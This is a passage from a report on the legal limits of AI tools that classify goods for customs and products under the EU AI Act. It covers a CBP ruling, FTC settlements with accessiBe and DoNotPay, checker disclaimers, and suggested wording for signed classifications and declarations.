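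The U.S. Code's *Customs brokers* section includes classification in its definition of "customs business". Anyone who transacts customs business as a broker needs a licence, according to eCFR's *License and permit required*, but importers acting solely on their own account don't. Intentionally working without a required licence brings a penalty for each transaction, according to CustomsMobile's *Transacting customs business without a license*. A company can therefore run a classification model on its own imports without a licence, but it is less clear whether a software company can sell codes to others without one.

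CBP addressed this in a ruling of 16 January 2026, summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*. The ruling concerned a foreign online platform without a broker's licence that connected importers with brokers for a fee. Importers could enter a product's name, material and use, and an AI tool suggested subheadings. The number of suggestions depended on how specific the information was.

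| What the platform offered | CBP's view |
|---|---|
| Passing an importer's documents to a licensed broker | Allowed, as long as the platform doesn't help decide what the broker receives |
| Suggesting codes of up to six digits | Allowed, as general information unconnected to a particular import |
| Suggesting eight or ten digits to customers who had hired a broker through the platform | Not allowed without a licence, because it directs them how to prepare the entry |
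| Scanning shipping documents and filling in the entry form | Not allowed without a licence, because it prepares a document for filing |

The line falls roughly where the tools become less accurate, since they do much better at six digits than at ten. But CBP based its reasoning on who prepares the entry, not on the tool's accuracy, so a better model would not change the answer. A human check by the platform would not change it either, unless the person checking held a licence. A licensed broker could presumably use the same software to classify goods to ten digits and take responsibility for the result.

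As the firm summarises it, the ruling doesn't settle whether an unlicensed vendor may suggest a ten-digit code to a customer whose broker has no connection with the vendor. Lawyers had already criticised an earlier ruling that treated advice on a code as part of preparing the entry. Business Law Today's *Customs Business Confusion* asks whether a supplier who prints the tariff code on an invoice, which is common in international trade, would then be breaking the law. Until CBP clarifies this, a vendor that sells to American importers should probably stop at six digits or work through a licensed broker.

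An importer who wants certainty about a classification can ask for a binding ruling. In the United States, a ruling binds the customs service for the goods it describes until the service modifies or revokes it. The EU's equivalent, binding tariff information, binds the trader who holds it and the customs authorities in every member state. A ruling is the closest thing in customs to a certificate of classification, and it comes from a customs authority instead of the tool's vendor. It protects the importer only if the goods match the description, so it may not apply if the tool assumed the wrong material. The tool can help by drafting the request and listing the facts that the code depends on.

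### accessiBe and DoNotPay

In two cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, took action against vendors that promised more than their software delivered. Neither case concerned a classification tool, but both vendors offered their products as replacements for expert work on legal compliance.

accessiBe sells a plug-in called accessWidget that uses AI to adapt websites for people with disabilities. It advertised that the plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard. One advertisement promised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year, according to the law firm Fredrikson. In its complaint of January 2025, the FTC alleged that on a number of sites the plug-in had failed to make basic parts such as menus, headings, tables and images accessible. It also alleged that the company had presented paid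 reviews as independent opinions.

The FTC approved its final order against accessiBe by three votes to none and announced it on 22 April 2025 (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *FTC Settles with accessiBe for Misleading Statements About WCAG Compliance*, 2025). accessiBe had to pay $1 million. The order bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence (FTC announcement). The company must also disclose certain limits of those products before customers commit to paying (FTC letters about the case).

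DoNotPay sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It had to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional service (FTC case summary).

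Both orders bind only the companies that settled, and the allegations never went to trial. But the agency allowed claims about performance if the companies had evidence for them, and a vendor of classification tools can apply the same test to its own advertising.

- "Makes your product compliant with the AI Act" fails whatever the evidence, because classifying a product doesn't change it.
- "As accurate as a customs broker" could be true one day, but the vendor would have to test the tool and brokers on the same goods. Experts were far ahead in the 2025 test on e-commerce listings.
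- "Matched the published six-digit code for 64.2% of 632 listings, with Qwen3.6-plus, in May 2026" is a claim that a buyer can check. It would need revising whenever the vendor changed the model.

Fredrikson reports that scores of accessiBe's customers have been sued over inaccessible websites despite paying for a compliance product. A provider that misclassifies its software on a tool's advice is in much the same position, because the AI Act puts the duties on the provider.

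### What the checkers disclaim

Most providers of compliance checkers promise far less than accessiBe did. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page describes a beta version that helps users understand which rules "may apply". An earlier version of the page introduced the checker as a tool to clarify the Act's obligations, which sounds more definite. The website's *Legal notice* describes the site's information as general, not legal advice, and not necessarily complete, accurate or up to date. The Commission accepts no liability for that information.

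National bodies describe the Commission's tool in similar terms. The Czech Telecommunication Office warns that the tool's output is not an official position of the Commission and recommends consulting a lawyer before applying it. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, calls the result an initial assessment based on what the user entered. The private checker *AI Compliance Compass* is presented as educational and non-binding, and it refers users to the official tool of the same name from Germany's Federal Network Agency. Someone who sees only a printed report with that title could easily mistake one tool for the other.

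The Commission's own checker carries no more legal weight than a private one. An authority that re-examines a classification under Article 80 looks at the conditions and the guidelines, and the checker's result does not bind it.

These disclaimers are accurate, and a vendor needs them, since no tool can guarantee that the facts a user typed in are correct. But they limit only what the vendor promises, not what the user does with the report. Suppose a small software company runs its recruitment product through a checker and gets "not high-risk". The sales team attaches the report to an offer to a city council, without the website's notice that the result is not legal advice. The council's purchasing officer sees an EU logo and a risk level, and files the report as proof. If the system is in fact high-risk, the council won't know that it must, among other duties, assign competent people to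 oversee the system and register its use in the EU database.

The tool's vendor designs the report and can easily make misuse harder, even if readers bear some responsibility for what they sign and wording won't stop every determined salesperson. It can print the limits beside the class instead of on a separate page, along with the facts the user entered and the date of the legal text, and drop green ticks and words such as "passed" and "approved". Specific limits are also more useful than general ones. A council can't check anything based on "not legal advice", but if the report reads "exempt, if the software does not score applicants", the purchasing officer knows to ask the software's vendor whether it does.

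A buyer who needs more than a checker's report can ask the provider for the Article 6(4) assessment and the register entry, or for the declaration of conformity if the system is high-risk. Only authorities have a legal right to demand the assessment, but a buyer can require it in the contract.

### Wording for each stage

A proposal, a confirmed classification and a declaration contain different claims, and different people are responsible for them. The table gives possible wording for each claim about version 3.2 of a recruitment product that scores applicants.

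| Stage | Wording | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | "Proposed class: high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 4(a), of the AI Act as in force since 27 July 2026. Basis: the product sheet of 2 November 2026, which describes a suitability score for each applicant. No person has confirmed this proposal. It does not assess whether the software meets any requirement." | Nobody. The software adds its version and the date. |
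| Confirmed classification | "I have read the product sheet, the manual and the website. I classify version 3.2 as high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 4(a), because the score evaluates applicants. I made no changes to the proposal. We will review this class if the product's purpose or the law changes." | The responsible person at the provider, with name, role and date |
| EU declaration of conformity | "This declaration is issued under the sole responsibility of the provider. Version 3.2 meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and its processing of personal data complies with Regulation (EU) 2016/679." | A person authorised to sign for the provider, after the conformity assessment |

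The confirmation is in the first person because it records what the reviewer did. A reviewer who read only the product sheet would be signing a false statement about the manual and the website, and may hesitate to do so. Requiring the wording doesn't ensure that reviewers read the documents, so the company should still test them.

Besides these two sentences, Annex V of the Act requires the declaration to include details such as the provider's name and address, the standards applied, any notified body, and the place and date. A tool can fill in most of this. It should not produce the text until someone has entered the date and result of the conformity assessment, because a finished-looking declaration is easy to sign too early. It makes sense to store the confirmed classification with the declaration for the same ten years.

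If the software is exempt, the provider makes no declaration. The provider can tell customers, "We have classified this software as exempt under Article 6(3)(a) and registered it in the EU database," but should leave out "certified" and "approved by the EU".

For a screen protector, a suitable proposal from a customs tool could be "Possible subheading: 3919.90, if the film is self-adhesive. The listing does not mention adhesive." The importer or a licensed broker then asks the seller whether the film is self-adhesive, chooses the code and files the entry under their own name. Customs may still choose a different code.
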